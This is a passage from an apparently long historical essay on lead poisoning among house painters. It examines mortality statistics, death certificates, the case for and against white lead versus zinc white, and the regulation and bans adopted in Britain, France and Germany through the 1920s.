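| Earthenware workers | 1,493 | 10 | 33 |

Painters and plumbers had 114 excess deaths on this scale. Deaths that doctors certified as lead poisoning accounted for 22 of these (23 minus 1), and deaths from Bright's disease accounted for 39 (74 minus 35), nearly twice as many.

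If lead caused all the extra kidney deaths, it accounted for 61 of the excess deaths, and doctors had named it in only 22 of them, about a third. If lead caused only half of the extra kidney deaths, doctors had named it in a little over half of the deaths it caused. Either way, a count of deaths certified as lead poisoning would miss a large part of the harm.

The other trades in the table give some support to this reading. Lead workers had the most certified lead deaths and also the most deaths from Bright's disease. File-makers, who cut files on a bed of lead, came second on both measures, and painters and plumbers came third. Earthenware workers do not fit the pattern. They had ten times as many certified lead deaths as men in general but no excess of Bright's disease, possibly because the heading included many people who never touched the lead glaze. Legge and Goadby warned that several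 of these headings covered jobs with no contact with lead.

The same figures give little support to drink as an alternative explanation for the extra deaths among painters. The figure for deaths from alcoholism was 13 among painters and plumbers, compared with 16 among all men. This is a crude test, since a doctor might record another cause of death to spare a family's feelings. Turpentine is harder to rule out because it can also damage the kidneys.

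Counting plumbers with painters may have made painters look safer than they were. In the American death certificates that Hoffman studied, lead poisoning killed 25 plumbers and 841 painters in eleven years. Hoffman estimated that the country had about 100,000 plumbers, too many for the size of the trade to explain the gap. If British plumbers were also at much lower risk, the lead figure for painters alone would have been higher than 23.

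Painters and plumbers also had more deaths than other men from diseases of the nervous system (133 against 105) and from tuberculosis of the lungs (213 against 186). Lead may have contributed to the deaths from nervous disease, but Legge and Goadby rejected the idea that it caused the tuberculosis. They thought the table gave clear evidence only for Bright's disease. Painters had fewer deaths than other men from diseases of the heart and circulation, although chronic kidney disease might be expected to increase such deaths.

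Doctors' habits could also change the number of certified lead deaths even if the amount of disease stayed the same. In British factories, lead poisoning cases fell from 3,761 in the five years to 1904 to 3,001 in the next five, but deaths rose from 131 to 144. Legge and Goadby thought doctors had become more willing to attribute lead workers' deaths from kidney disease to lead. Factory doctors had a reason to learn this habit because the Home Office followed up their reports, but house painters' doctors had no similar routine to learn it from.

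### American death certificates

In the late 1890s, Hamilton lived at Hull House, a settlement in working-class Chicago where educated residents lived among poorer neighbours. In her autobiography, Hamilton (1943), she recalled hearing there about painters disabled by lead palsy. In 1909 Illinois began an inquiry into occupational diseases, and she became its chief investigator. She concentrated on lead and visited 304 workplaces. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics then published a bulletin devoted to house painting and related trades, Hamilton and Neill's *Hygiene of the Painters' Trade* (1913).

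Fourteen years later, Hoffman's bulletin for the same bureau instead used transcripts of the original certificates for deaths from chronic lead poisoning between 1914 and 1924. The certificates came from the "registration area", the part of the United States whose death records the Census Bureau accepted for its national statistics. Painters accounted for 841 of the 1,592 deaths. Printers, the next largest group in a recognised lead trade, accounted for 67. The painters died at an average age of 51.

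Hoffman also listed the other conditions that doctors had written on the painters' certificates. Nephritis, or inflammation of the kidneys, was the most common and appeared on 193. Heart disease appeared on 113, and paralysis, the best-known sign of lead poisoning in a painter, on only 23. Another 152 certificates mentioned no complication.

These figures agree with the British evidence that lead poisoning and kidney disease often occurred together, but they can't show how many lead deaths doctors missed. The Census Bureau classified a death as lead poisoning if the certificate listed lead as the main or a contributory cause. Hoffman therefore saw the certificates of painters whose doctors had written both "nephritis" and "lead", but not those with only "nephritis". The British mortality table covered all causes, so it could reveal an excess of such deaths. Hoffman's 841 is best treated as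 a minimum, although on a few of the certificates the doctor had written "probably".

Hoffman assumed that the death certificates were roughly complete and correct, but his count of deaths among battery workers made him doubt it. The certificates recorded only five in eleven years, although an earlier survey of five large storage-battery factories had found 164 cases of lead poisoning among 915 workers in 1913 alone. Hoffman thought that most of the cases had been mild, which may be right, but he also suspected that some certificates were wrong.

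Painters were as hard to identify from the certificates as lead was. In 103 of the 1,592 deaths, the occupation was unknown or the person had retired. Another 93 were labourers whose type of work was not recorded, and 61 were farmers, who Hoffman thought might have painted their own buildings. Eighteen were carpenters and woodworkers, two of whom had also been painters, according to their certificates. One was a salesman for a paint and glass firm who may once have worked with the paint himself.

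Some of these people were probably painters whom the count had missed, but others had nothing to do with paint. In Maine, lead water pipes caused nearly all the deaths from lead poisoning, and they could poison people whatever work they had done.

### How many painters were there?

Calculating a rate of illness requires knowing how many people were exposed. Legge and Goadby had good figures for this in a few factory trades. In white lead works, the law required regular medical examinations, which showed roughly how many people worked with lead. About 1,495 people were examined in 1910 and 34 became cases of lead poisoning, a rate of 22 per thousand. Nobody had a similar count for house painters, just as many lists of AI incidents today do not include the number of people who used the system.

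Hoffman used the membership of American painters' unions as a substitute for the total number of painters, which gave him 1.09 deaths per thousand members in 1914 and 0.79 in 1924. These rates were too high because he counted the deaths of painters outside the unions but left those painters out of the denominator. He knew that some painters did not belong to a union, but he thought there were few of them and mistakenly concluded that his rates were slightly too low.

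The error could be large. One speaker in the 1924 debate said that about 80,000 of Britain's 150,000 operative painters did not belong to a union. If the proportion was similar in America, the true rate was less than half of Hoffman's. But Hoffman also lacked data on the deaths of union members in states outside the registration area, which made his rate too low.

Union membership also rose and fell for reasons unrelated to lead. Between 1919 and 1920 it jumped from 82,700 to 103,100, while painters' deaths fell only from 72 to 67, so Hoffman's rate dropped from 0.87 to 0.65 deaths per thousand members. If membership had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen only to 0.81, so most of the apparent improvement came from recruitment. Hoffman called his table suggestive of a decline, and it can't support a much stronger claim.

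Even an exact count of painters would have been an imperfect denominator for rates of illness and death. Butterworth, who spoke for the master painters at Mackenzie's inquiry, said that painters spent less than half their time painting, because they also hung wallpaper, plastered, cleaned, varnished and whitewashed. A rate per painter therefore understates the danger of an hour spent rubbing down lead paint.

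As a result, British estimates of the rate of lead poisoning among painters differed widely. In the 1924 debate Edward Harney, a barrister and MP, cited a government committee that had put the 1914 rate at 4.5 per thousand. The inspectors knew of 207 cases that year, which is only 1.4 per thousand if there were 150,000 painters. The committee must have assumed a much smaller trade or added unreported cases. The trade may have changed in size over the ten years, but hardly by enough to explain a threefold difference.

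Both sides in that debate used figures that need correcting. Davies, who wanted the ban, told the House there had been 42 cases and 15 deaths among painters in 1921, and 70 cases and 24 deaths in 1923. Hoffman's tables show that the 1923 figures included plumbers and the 1921 figures did not. Among house painters alone, cases rose from 42 to 53 and deaths from 15 to 17.

Harney opposed the ban. He sat for a constituency with a large interest in white lead, and three years later he represented its manufacturers at Mackenzie's inquiry. He told the House that the death rate of painters, plumbers and glaziers was 12.31 per thousand, lower than the 13.85 for working men in general. He did not say whether those figures allowed for age, as the figures for 1900 to 1902 had. He added that lead poisoning killed only 0.23 per thousand of the group each year, and he quoted a statistician who called the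 risk "relatively trivial". That rate left out every painter whose doctor had certified kidney disease without mentioning lead.

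## Why did a known poison stay on sale?

Patchy statistics made white lead easier to defend, but they don't fully explain why it stayed on sale. Between 1838 and 1847, two factories sent 1,898 lead patients to Paris hospitals, about three-fifths of the total. Combes wrote in *Report upon the manufacture of ceruse or white lead* (1850, reprinted 2019), a study for the French Academy of Sciences, that the figures circulated widely. Lestel found in *La production de céruse en France au XIXe siècle* (2002) that French output still kept growing until the First World War.

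### A legal poison

Judith Rainhorn argues that French officials, legislators and manufacturers knew white lead made people ill and accepted the illness for the sake of industry. Magda Fahrni's review, *Judith Rainhorn, Blanc de plomb. Histoire d’un poison légal*, quotes her description of this as the "passive approval of collective poisoning". Drawing on government files, medical reports, company records and union minutes, Rainhorn found that even the civil servants responsible for public health tacitly went along with employers. She calls this the cult of the "smoking chimney", borrowing from another historian.

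The Maison Française d'Oxford's summary of the book *Blanc de plomb. Histoire d'un poison légal* (2020) describes the poisoning as the object of "almost general consent". The word "consent" fits ministers and manufacturers better than painters, who could often avoid lead paint only by turning down work.

Rainhorn's argument depends heavily on timing. Doctors had most of the evidence about painters by 1839, but public alarm rose in the 1840s and 1850s, faded, and returned around 1900. She told Décision & Stratégie Santé that French newspapers at times ran an article every day on the danger to house painters, and that such a scandal lasted four or five years before a long period of amnesia. The alarm faded while the medical knowledge remained, which suggests that knowledge alone was not enough to produce it.

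To explain this pattern, Rainhorn borrows the idea of "regimes of perceptibility" from Michelle Murphy, a historian of sick building syndrome (ailments that people attribute to the building they work in). These regimes are the social conditions that determine when people notice a danger and when they overlook it. For white lead, Rainhorn's conditions include the slow spread of Tanquerel's enormous treatise, the arrival of substitutes, the growth of workers' organisations, and changing views of what a society should tolerate. In a lecture abstract on Oxford Talks, *The history of poisons*, she concludes that scientific and medical knowledge "is not a defence against industrial poisoning".

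The idea would be circular if the only evidence that conditions had changed were the alarm itself, but there is other evidence for some of the changes. In 1848 a revolution had just brought in a republican government, and a Paris contractor was selling zinc white on a large scale. Around 1900 France was passing its first social laws, and painters had unions. Builders could also buy zinc white in the decades between, when there was little alarm, so a substitute was evidently not enough by itself to keep people concerned. With only two episodes in one country, it is hard to say which of the other conditions mattered most.

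"Amnesia" also describes the newspapers better than the health authorities. From 1881, the chemist Armand Gautier reported on lead poisoning to the Paris health council every three or four years. Rainhorn's charge against officials is more serious because Gautier's figures gave them current evidence even when the public had lost interest.

### Poverty, dirt and drink

Louis-René Villermé, the best-known French hygienist of the period, published a survey of workers' physical and moral condition in 1840. Rainhorn credits him and his successors with recognising that social conditions could cause disease. But she thinks that blaming poverty for workers' illnesses also took blame away from the poisons they handled, and that Villermé deliberately ignored lead.

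His motive is hard to establish. The survey was about cotton, wool and silk workers, for whom poverty was a much better explanation than lead. But the theory caused a problem when others applied it to the lead trades. Poverty might explain why a man took a dusty job, but the dust still poisoned him, and higher wages or better housing would not have removed it.

Even reformers found it hard to separate the effects of lead from those of everything else in a worker's life. In 1902, Leclerc de Pulligny, a government engineer who worked on an official book about industrial poisons, suspected that very many people had lead poisoning, but called this "a simple impression". He thought it very difficult to distinguish the effects of lead from those of alcohol, stale air, sexual excess, hurried meals, and worry about money and politics (quoted in Rainhorn's 2010 article, reprinted by ENS Paris-Saclay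 in *Santé et Travail. Enjeux des mobilisations au cours du premier XXe siècle*, 2019). His argument was reasonable for pallor and general weakness, but poor for colic or wrist-drop, which doctors had been tracing to lead for decades.

Advice about washing and drinking had a similar effect, because it made the sick man responsible for his illness. Some of the recommended precautions hardly worked. One factory mask, a sponge between two pieces of wire gauze, needed soaping every day and was so hot that men kept lifting it to breathe. The men at Clichy gave it up because they kept touching their faces with lead-covered fingers. Few men wore gloves, and Combes noted that gloves gave too little protection and made it harder to pick the white lead off the metal.

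Manufacturers and doctors who blamed workers' habits might have expected illness to vary from man to man. It varied enormously from factory to factory. Lestel collected these figures, mostly from Gautier's work:

| Factory | Lead poisoning cases a year per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| Clichy, near Paris (1880) | about 460 |
| Bezançon, Paris (1880) | about 33 |
| Most Lille factories (1876–1879) | 20 to 50 |
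| Portillon, near Tours (1878) | 10 |
| Lefebvre, Lille (1876–1879) | 4 to 6 |

Clichy's rate could exceed 100 because men went to hospital repeatedly and others replaced those who left. The comparison is rough, since many Lille workers lived with their families and recovered at home. But differences in cleanliness or drinking can hardly explain a forty-fold gap between Clichy and Portillon. Red lead doesn't explain it either, because both factories made it. Portillon never let its white lead become a dry powder, while men at Clichy beat it off the metal dry and ground it in open machines. Clichy's workers kept going to hospital until the factory closed in 1882.

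For painters, the best test of the theory came from Lille in 1906. The local painters' union asked a doctor, Désiré Verhaeghe, to examine 131 men who were still working. Most were union members, and Verhaeghe believed that they drank less and kept themselves cleaner than other painters. More than 40 per cent nevertheless had chronic lead colic. Another 13 per cent had chronic digestive trouble, and 8 per cent had chronic pain in their joints and muscles, though lead was only a possible cause of these. Painters who felt ill may have been more likely to volunteer for the examination. Even so, Verhaeghe's results are hard to reconcile with the promise that a clean, sober painter would be safe.

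### Who paid for the illness?

One defence of dangerous work is that the wage already includes payment for the risk. Rainhorn finds this belief mainly in the United States, where economic liberals treated occupational disease as an implied term of the employment contract. Traces of it also appear in France, where Théodore Lefebvre's firm in Lille credited its "relatively high" wages with keeping its men, and the Bezançon brothers recalled in 1867 that their industry had once struggled to find workers. White lead makers probably had to pay extra to recruit men.

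A wage can compensate for a risk only if the worker knows roughly how large it is and can afford to refuse. Many of the men Tanquerel saw had gone into white lead work because their own trade was slack. Painters faced a slower and less certain danger than these men did, which made it harder to set a wage for. The French painters' unions bargained mainly over pay and hours, and when Paris painters struck in October 1898 they did not mention white lead. They may have accepted the danger as part of the trade or, as Rainhorn suggests, seen illness as a minor part of a larger exploitation. The wage also stopped when a painter could no longer hold a brush, and a wage agreed without any discussion of lead is weak evidence that employers were paying for the danger.

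Public hospitals bore much of the cost of treatment. Lefebvre was unusual among the makers in retaining a doctor and paying for his workers' medicines. In Lille, the hospital management sent the bills for lead patients directly to the factory owners, according to the interviewer from Décision & Stratégie Santé. Rainhorn dates this to the 1880s and 1890s, when parliament was debating who should pay for accidents and diseases caused by work.

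Billing did not solve the problem in Lille, even though an owner who paid for every hospital admission would save money by reducing the dust. Inspections in 1893 and 1898 found that factories rarely followed the rules on changing rooms, washing and sweeping. In 1898 the prefect issued new rules because so many patients with lead poisoning were in the city's Saint-Sauveur hospital.

Billing employers would have worked even less well for painters. A hospital could trace a factory worker to one owner, but a painter might have absorbed lead while working for a dozen contractors. France did not extend its work-accident compensation law to lead poisoning until 1919.

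French courts did hear cases about lead in this period, most famously the Pouchon affair of 1843 to 1844 (spelled Ponchon in some sources). *Lead Poisoning in France around 1840* (Bertomeu Sánchez, 2021) describes how the trial led doctors and lawyers to argue about whether chemical tests were reliable and whether juries could judge poisoning cases at all. A 2019 conference paper on the case, also titled *Lead Poisoning in France around 1840*, explains that toxicologists' expertise did so little for workers because they had developed their methods for prosecutors, who needed proof that a corpse contained a small amount of poison.

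Nobody doubted that white lead factories contained poison. Workers needed someone to find out how much dust they were breathing and how to reduce it, which a test on a corpse could not do. The paper concludes that toxicologists and judges largely neglected industrial poisoning throughout the century.

### The manufacturers' influence

The clearest case of industry influence made the work more dangerous. In the early 1820s, hospital managers told the interior minister that they were admitting large numbers of lead patients. He turned to an advisory committee on manufacturing. Its members included Thénard, the chemist who had devised the process used at the Clichy factory; his colleague Gay-Lussac; and Roard, who ran the factory. Clichy produced white lead as a fine powder, while its competitors in Lille sold solid cakes. The committee blamed the illness on moulding powder into cakes.

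A law of 1823 then banned the cakes and required makers to sell only powder. The Lille firms had to grind their cakes into dust, the most harmful form of the pigment. The committee's experts were among the best chemists in France, but three of them had ties to one producer. The government repealed the mistaken law in 1825, only after that producer's rivals in Lille protested.

In 1849 the Lille makers had reason to worry about their trade, because the Paris hospital figures were circulating along with news of zinc white. Lefebvre and another firm, Poelmann Brothers, sent the Academy of Sciences medical certificates stating that none of their 150 workers had had colic for more than a year. They asked for an official inspection, and the Academy agreed.

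For their report, Combes and his colleagues visited the factories in the Paris area and all but one of those around Lille. They recommended separating and grinding white lead under water and selling it as a paste in oil, which would also have spared painters from mixing dry powder. But Combes mentioned zinc white only in passing. He wrote that attempts to substitute it for white lead had mostly failed because of its price or for other reasons, and he treated those other reasons as outside his subject. The makers had asked whether white lead could be manufactured safely, so the Academy did not consider whether painters should be using it.

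Charles Expert-Bezançon, one of the largest white lead manufacturers in France, was also a senator when parliament considered banning white lead in painting. The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, voted for the ban in June 1903, but the Senate set up an inquiry before deciding. It chose as rapporteur Alcide Treille, a doctor who had opposed compulsory smallpox vaccination and the compulsory reporting of infectious diseases. Many people at the time saw the inquiry as a way to delay the bill, and the ban did not become law until 1909.

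The chemist and deputy Jules-Louis Breton, who steered the bill through the Chamber, gave his side in *L'interdiction de la céruse dans l'industrie de la peinture* (Breton, 1905). His committee had reported within days, and the manufacturers reasonably objected that it had not studied the question properly. The committee then heard manufacturers, contractors, painters and doctors, and came to the same conclusion. By the time the Senate began again, the demand for more study was much harder to justify. According to Rainhorn, repeatedly requesting research that already exists is one of the standard ways to delay action on a poison.

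Lestel judges the manufacturers less harshly. She shows that the leading firms spent decades trying to reduce dust, and that Lefebvre gave his competitors the plans of his machines. Rainhorn accepts that the factories improved, but argues that the improvements helped society tolerate the product. The two views are compatible, because Lestel also concludes that the good results of the best firms hid conditions in the worst ones. Conditions in Lefebvre's factory also didn't show what painters were exposed to when they sanded a door.

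Influence of this kind explains delays and badly framed inquiries better than it explains why white lead stayed on sale throughout the century. Between 1849 and 1852, French ministers told public builders to use zinc white, but white lead stayed on sale even then.

### Zinc white

Zinc white is zinc oxide, a white powder that painters can also grind into oil. The idea of replacing white lead with it came from Dijon, where Courtois, a laboratory assistant at the local academy, and the chemist Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau promoted it in the late eighteenth century. Breton dates their work to the early 1770s, but other accounts put it around 1780 or a little later.

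At first zinc white was far too expensive. Breton gives a price of 8 to 12 francs a kilogram. Guyton offered to supply it for 1.25 francs if someone would order 6,000 pounds, which suggests that the price was high partly because production was small-scale. An official naval commission reported in its favour in the 1780s, and three eminent chemists argued for it again in 1808. Neither effort brought the price down enough, and for decades afterwards hardly anyone discussed zinc white.

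Jean Leclaire brought down the price of zinc white. He had started as a house painter and built up a large contracting business that shared its profits with the workers. He began experimenting with zinc white in 1835 and later opened a factory near Paris. According to Breton, its two furnaces could produce 6,000 kilograms a day, and Leclaire sold the pigment for a little over 70 francs per 100 kilograms. This was less than a tenth of the eighteenth-century price, and Breton says it made zinc paint cost about the same as lead paint.

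If Breton's figure is right, the factory could have produced some 1,800 tonnes of zinc white in a year of 300 working days. France made about 6,500 tonnes of white lead in 1850, so Leclaire alone could not have replaced it all, but he had shown that zinc white could be made on a large scale. In Britain, Timbs, who mistakenly believed that Leclaire worked in Edinburgh, reported in *Mechanical an Useful arts. House-Painting* (1849, reprinted 2020) that zinc white appeared to have all the qualities of white lead.

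The French government responded quickly. In December 1848 the minister of public works appointed a commission to examine Leclaire's methods, and his successor soon banned white lead in public works. In 1852 the interior minister told prefects to require zinc white in the buildings of their departments and to recommend it to mayors.

These orders made no visible difference to the production of white lead. They did not cover private building, the much larger market, and even public builders seem to have stopped following them. In December 1900 the ministry of public works had to exclude white lead from its sites again. Breton blamed habit for the failure. Lestel reports a more practical reason. Painters complained that zinc white covered badly and did not hold as well on walls.

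The painters were probably right that zinc white covered less well than white lead. Rainhorn calls its covering power excellent, but most of the other evidence is against her. Because zinc white needs more oil, most painters had to apply the fourth coat that Legge and Goadby allowed for. Palladino, in *Les peintures au blanc de zinc des XIXe et XXe siècles*, a study of artists' oil paintings, also describes its covering power as weaker. Robinson, in *How a Norwegian chemist defeated lead paint*, says zinc white was still expensive to manufacture in the mid-nineteenth century, which casts some doubt on Breton's claim that the price problem was over. Even at equal prices, a fourth coat meant a third more brushwork and another wait for the paint to dry.

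### The case for white lead

A sensible defender of white lead could admit that it was poisonous and still argue for keeping it on sale. He could say that it covered better in fewer coats and stood up to rain, and that builders had tried the substitute on government orders and disliked it. He could also argue that the danger was in the dust, which the best factories had shown how to control without giving up the product. If makers sold white lead as a paste and painters rubbed down with water, most of the harm might disappear.

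He could also point out that the yearly risk to a painter looked small. Gautier counted about 250 cases among 14,000 Paris house painters around 1880, or 1.8 per cent. In the white lead and red lead factories, there were more cases each year than workers.

This last argument was the weakest. Painters ran the risk every year, and at 1.8 per cent a year about four in ten would have at least one attack in a thirty-year career, if all ran the same risk. Gautier's count also missed men who stayed at home. The argument from the factories was better, because wet methods had reduced illness there. But a painter had no fixed machine to enclose, and ordinary sandpaper fell apart when wet.

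A British government committee, which took evidence on lead paint from 1911, examined the technical claims more fully. George Patterson, a clerk of works at the Office of Works, described trials of zinc paint on large public buildings, including Buckingham Palace. He had thickened the paint by raising the proportion of zinc oxide to between 60 and 70 per cent, and had added a manganese compound to the oil to speed up drying. So zinc white was a poor direct replacement in the old recipes, as lead paint's defenders had said, but they were wrong to treat its thinness and slow drying as faults that nobody could correct.

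Outdoor durability remained in dispute. The master painters' association objected that Patterson's trials had lasted only four to six years, too short to prove that the paint would survive the weather. The objection was fair, particularly for window sills, and zinc paint tends to form a more brittle film that can crack. Titanium oxide, a white pigment that the whole trade accepted, did not reach the French market until 1922.

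Indoors, however, paint did not have to withstand rain, so white lead's main remaining advantage over zinc white was that it needed one fewer coat.

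## What brought regulation, and did it work?

Britain regulated the factories that made white lead more than forty years before it protected the house painters who used it. Recorded poisoning in the factories fell steeply. Governments argued for decades over whether to protect painters by banning the pigment or only the dustiest ways of working with it. Recorded cases among British painters fell most sharply during a wartime shortage of lead.

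### The factories

The Factory and Workshop Act of 1883 required every white lead works to hold a certificate from a factory inspector. To get one, the owner had to ventilate the stacks and stoves and provide washing facilities, overalls, respirators and a place to eat. These measures did not end lead poisoning in the industry. In 1899 the Home Office learned of 399 cases, 111 of them at one factory.

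In June 1898 women had to stop working in the dangerous processes. Official doctors thought women were at least twice as susceptible to lead as men, and worried about its effects on the womb. The change protected women but did nothing about the dust, and many of the men hired to replace them soon fell ill. Of the 155 attacks that year for which the patient's length of service was recorded, 117 were in people who had worked there for six months or less.

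Special rules of 1899 and improvements that makers adopted around the same time dealt with the dust more directly. Owners put hoods and fans over the places where men packed dry white lead or mixed it with oil. They replaced carrying by hand with cranes and rails, and lowered the shelves in the drying stoves to ten feet. Some makers ground the wet pulp straight into oil, so it never became a powder. Doctors examined the workers regularly, which let them catch poisoning early.

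By 1909 the number of cases in white lead works had fallen to 32. The Home Office's figures for other trades suggest that the new measures deserve much of the credit:

| Trade | Rules requiring fans and medical examinations | Cases in 1900 | Cases in 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White lead | Yes | 358 | 32 |
| China and earthenware | Yes | 200 | 58 |
| Making paints and colours | Yes | 56 | 39 |
| Coach-building | No | 70 | 95 |
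| Smelting of metals | No | 34 | 66 |

Cases in coach-building rose by just over a third, but these counts don't account for the number of men employed. The motor-car industry was expanding, so the number of coach painters may have grown faster than the number of cases. If so, each man's risk fell. The figures show that coach painters were still falling ill, but not that their work had become more dangerous.

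A shrinking workforce alone cannot explain the fall in cases at white lead works. In 1910 the industry had about 22 cases per thousand workers. At that rate, 358 cases would have required about 16,000 workers, more than ten times the number doctors examined in 1910.

Some of the fall in cases probably came from employing the same men all year, not only from fans and medical examinations. An inquiry in 1898 found 60 cases per thousand workers at firms with a steady workforce and 390 per thousand at firms that relied on casual labour. Many men passed through each casual job in a year, and any of them could fall ill. Casual workers were also often poor men whom other employers had dismissed. The rate in 1910 was nearly two-thirds lower than at the steady firms of 1898 and 94 per cent lower than at the casual firms.

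The potteries provide better evidence because the Home Office counted their workers. They had 37 cases of lead poisoning per thousand lead workers in 1899 and 8 per thousand in 1909. The workforce hardly changed, so the fall was not just a result of fewer people doing the work, though safer glazes may have helped.

Factory cases also became milder. Surgeons classed 28 per cent of men's cases as severe in 1900 to 1909 and 18 per cent in 1910 to 1914, while the share with paralysis fell from 21 to 14 per cent. These figures come from the Bureau International du Travail's *L'emploi de la Céruse dans la Peinture* (1923), a French translation of a British government committee's report. The committee credited regulation, although doctors may also have begun to report milder cases. Among house painters, whose work was unregulated, 29 per cent of the cases that surgeons investigated in 1910 to 1914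 were severe.

### France bans white lead

French painters' unions did not mention white lead in their 1898 strike, but they took up the issue soon afterwards. Abel Craissac, who led their national federation, campaigned for a ban, and the union in Lille had its members medically examined in 1906.

France tried regulation first. In 1902 a government decree forbade house painters to use white lead unless it was already mixed with oil, and forbade dry rubbing down. Two years later the government extended the decree to all kinds of painting. On paper, French painters had the main protection that British painters would get in 1927. The campaigners still wanted a ban, and the law of 20 July 1909 prohibited white lead in all painting of buildings, inside and out.

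The law gave the trade about five years to adapt, but sources disagree on exactly when the ban began. The Bureau International du Travail's translation puts it five years after the law's promulgation, which would be the summer of 1914. The International Labour Office's *The Use of White Lead in Painting* (1921) gives 1 January 1915. Either way, the ban took effect around the start of the First World War, when France had few inspectors available to enforce it.

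*The Use of White Lead in Painting* is a translation of a memorandum by the Düsseldorf Chamber of Commerce, which opposed a ban in Germany. Citing an unnamed French informant, the chamber reported that officials had never applied the French law strictly and that it "now exists only on paper". It added that the French government had asked German factories for 2,000 tons of white lead for reconstruction after the war.

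The chamber wanted the French ban to look like a failure, so its informant's account needs confirmation. The request for 2,000 tons is more specific. If the chamber reported it correctly, the French state was still planning to use a great deal of white lead. The law allowed some uses of the pigment, so the request does not prove that builders were breaking the law. Still, French painters may not have stopped handling lead in 1915.

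### Germany wets the dust

In 1903 the German painters' union also petitioned the Reichstag to ban all lead paints in the trade, but the Reichstag refused. In 1905 the Federal Council issued an order, effective 1 January 1906, that required painters to dampen lead paint before rubbing it down and to clear away the sludge before it dried. Employers had to provide washing facilities, see that the men wore overalls, and give them a leaflet about the danger.

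The International Labour Office printed figures from two sick funds, which paid workers when they were ill. Because the funds knew how many members they had, the figures are rates:

| Year | Berlin fund: lead cases per 100 members | Berlin fund: all illness per 100 members | National painters' fund: lead cases per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | 10.7 | 48.8 | 2.4 |
| 1905 | 8.8 | 45.6 | 2.1 |
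| 1906 | 6.5 | 43.3 | 1.5 |
| 1909 | 6.0 | 43.2 | 1.9 |
| 1911 | 6.0 | 45.8 | 1.7 |
| 1912 | 4.8 | 46.7 | not given |

In Berlin the rate of lead poisoning more than halved in nine years, while illness of all kinds barely declined, so members probably weren't just claiming less often. The rate also dropped sharply in the order's first year. But it had started to fall before 1906, and there was little further improvement in the national fund after that year. The order probably helped, but how much is uncertain.

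The Düsseldorf chamber argued from these figures that regulation had worked so well that the danger of inhaling lead dust "may be regarded as non-existent", though the Berlin fund still had nearly five cases per hundred members in 1912. This is hard to reconcile with the chamber's other argument, that the figures were unreliable because painters worried about lead and doctors took their word for it. In Leipzig, lead poisoning had left an average of 210 men a year unable to work before the war, but only 19 in 1919. The fund's medical officer credited new blood tests, which he said could pick out hypochondriacs and malingerers. He may have been partly right, but white lead was also scarce in Germany just after the war.

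### Britain's first committees recommend a ban

In 1911 the Home Office appointed two committees to investigate lead paint, one for buildings and one for vehicles. The buildings committee reported in 1915, and all but one of its members recommended prohibiting lead paint almost completely. The vehicles committee reported in 1920 and unanimously recommended a ban.

The buildings committee had considered regulation and rejected it. It thought that prohibiting dry rubbing down was impractical, that proper washing facilities would be expensive, and that the difficulties of inspection could not be overcome. It could recommend a ban on lead paint because it believed zinc paints were good enough to replace it. The Office of Works, which looked after government buildings, had hardly used lead paint since 1907 and told the committee it was satisfied with the results.

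### A wartime shortage

Britain did not act on the buildings committee's report during the war, but the war had much the same effect as a ban. Soon after it began, the government took control of the lead trade and the production of lead paint fell sharply. The Bureau International du Travail gives the cases and deaths among house painters known to the Home Office up to 1922, and Mackenzie gives those for 1925:

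| Year | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 248 | 31 |
| 1914 | 207 | 35 |
| 1915 | 108 | 29 |
| 1916 | 52 | 15 |
| 1918 | 25 | 13 |
| 1920 | 46 | 21 |
| 1922 | 40 | 12 |
| 1925 | 88 | 9 |

By 1918 cases of lead poisoning had fallen by nine-tenths. The shortage of lead cannot account for all of this, because people also had less painting done during the war, many painters were in the army, and doctors did not have to report house painters' cases. Still, such a large fall is strong evidence that painters became much healthier when they stopped using lead.

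Deaths fell more slowly, as one would expect from a poison that often kills years after exposure. The painters who died in 1918 had mostly absorbed their lead years earlier, and some had since left the trade.

Latency may also explain why cases stayed low in the early 1920s, even though painters were again using large amounts of lead paint. The committee suggested, in a report translated by the Bureau International du Travail, that men who had entered the trade since the war had not yet absorbed enough lead to fall ill. The 88 cases in 1925 fit that explanation, although doctors may also have reported more cases because lead paint was in the news. An official who looked only at the 1922 figures could easily have concluded that the problem had gone away on its own.

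### The 1921 convention

In 1921 France put white lead on the agenda of the International Labour Conference in Geneva. The conference adopted a convention that prohibited white lead and lead sulphate in the interior painting of buildings. Countries that ratified it had until November 1927 to enforce the ban. They could exempt railway stations and industrial buildings after consulting employers and workers, and artistic painting was exempt everywhere. Ratifying countries also had to regulate the use of lead paint where it remained legal and collect statistics on poisoned painters.

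The convention was a compromise based on what the substitutes could do. Even many defenders of white lead accepted that other paints worked well indoors. The Düsseldorf chamber conceded that painters could manage without lead for interior top coats. The evidence for outdoor use was mixed. The chamber's master painters said that white lead lasted six to eight years outside and the substitutes only two or three. A Dutch government commission had found a smaller difference. In its tests, zinc paint held up as well as lead for five years on many outdoor surfaces, but failed sooner on window sills and other places where water collected.

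Sweden ratified the convention in 1923 and France in 1926. Britain, Germany and the United States never did.

### The 1923 committee

Shortly before the Geneva conference, the Home Office appointed a third committee, under the MP Sir Henry Norman, to re-examine the question. It did so mainly because some experts now blamed turpentine for much of painters' illness and the Office of Works had changed its mind about zinc paint.

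Kenneth Goadby, whose experiments had done much to prove the danger of lead dust, was the main witness against turpentine. He told the committee that it could cause colic and anaemia, and probably Bright's disease. He pointed out that painters had many more deaths from kidney disease than from certified lead poisoning, and that this gap was larger than among people who made lead goods.

The committee disagreed with him for several reasons. A statistician from the Registrar-General's office showed that lead workers were too few for a reliable comparison. Among file-makers, who used lead but not turpentine, the gap was far larger than among painters. Wrist-drop, which turpentine does not cause, affected nearly 18 per cent of the painters whose cases surgeons had investigated. The committee also visited workshops that used turpentine but hardly any lead. A London tram depot with 135 painters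 had no record of turpentine poisoning, and more than 300 painters at a railway works in Derby lost about as much time as other men there. Goadby admitted that he had no clinical evidence of chronic turpentine poisoning in people.

This was good evidence that lead caused most illness among painters. The evidence on kidney disease was weaker, because the committee learned little about men who had left these workshops, and Bright's disease might have appeared only after they left.

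The committee also dealt with the claim that lead poisoning was rare. Several decorating firms said they had never seen a case. The committee explained that the 1,079 cases reported among house painters between 1910 and 1914 came from 976 firms, only 55 of which had more than one. It then used the factories' ratio of deaths to cases to estimate how many painters' cases had gone unreported. The result for 1914 was 682 cases, or 4.5 per thousand, the rate Harney later quoted in the House of Commons.

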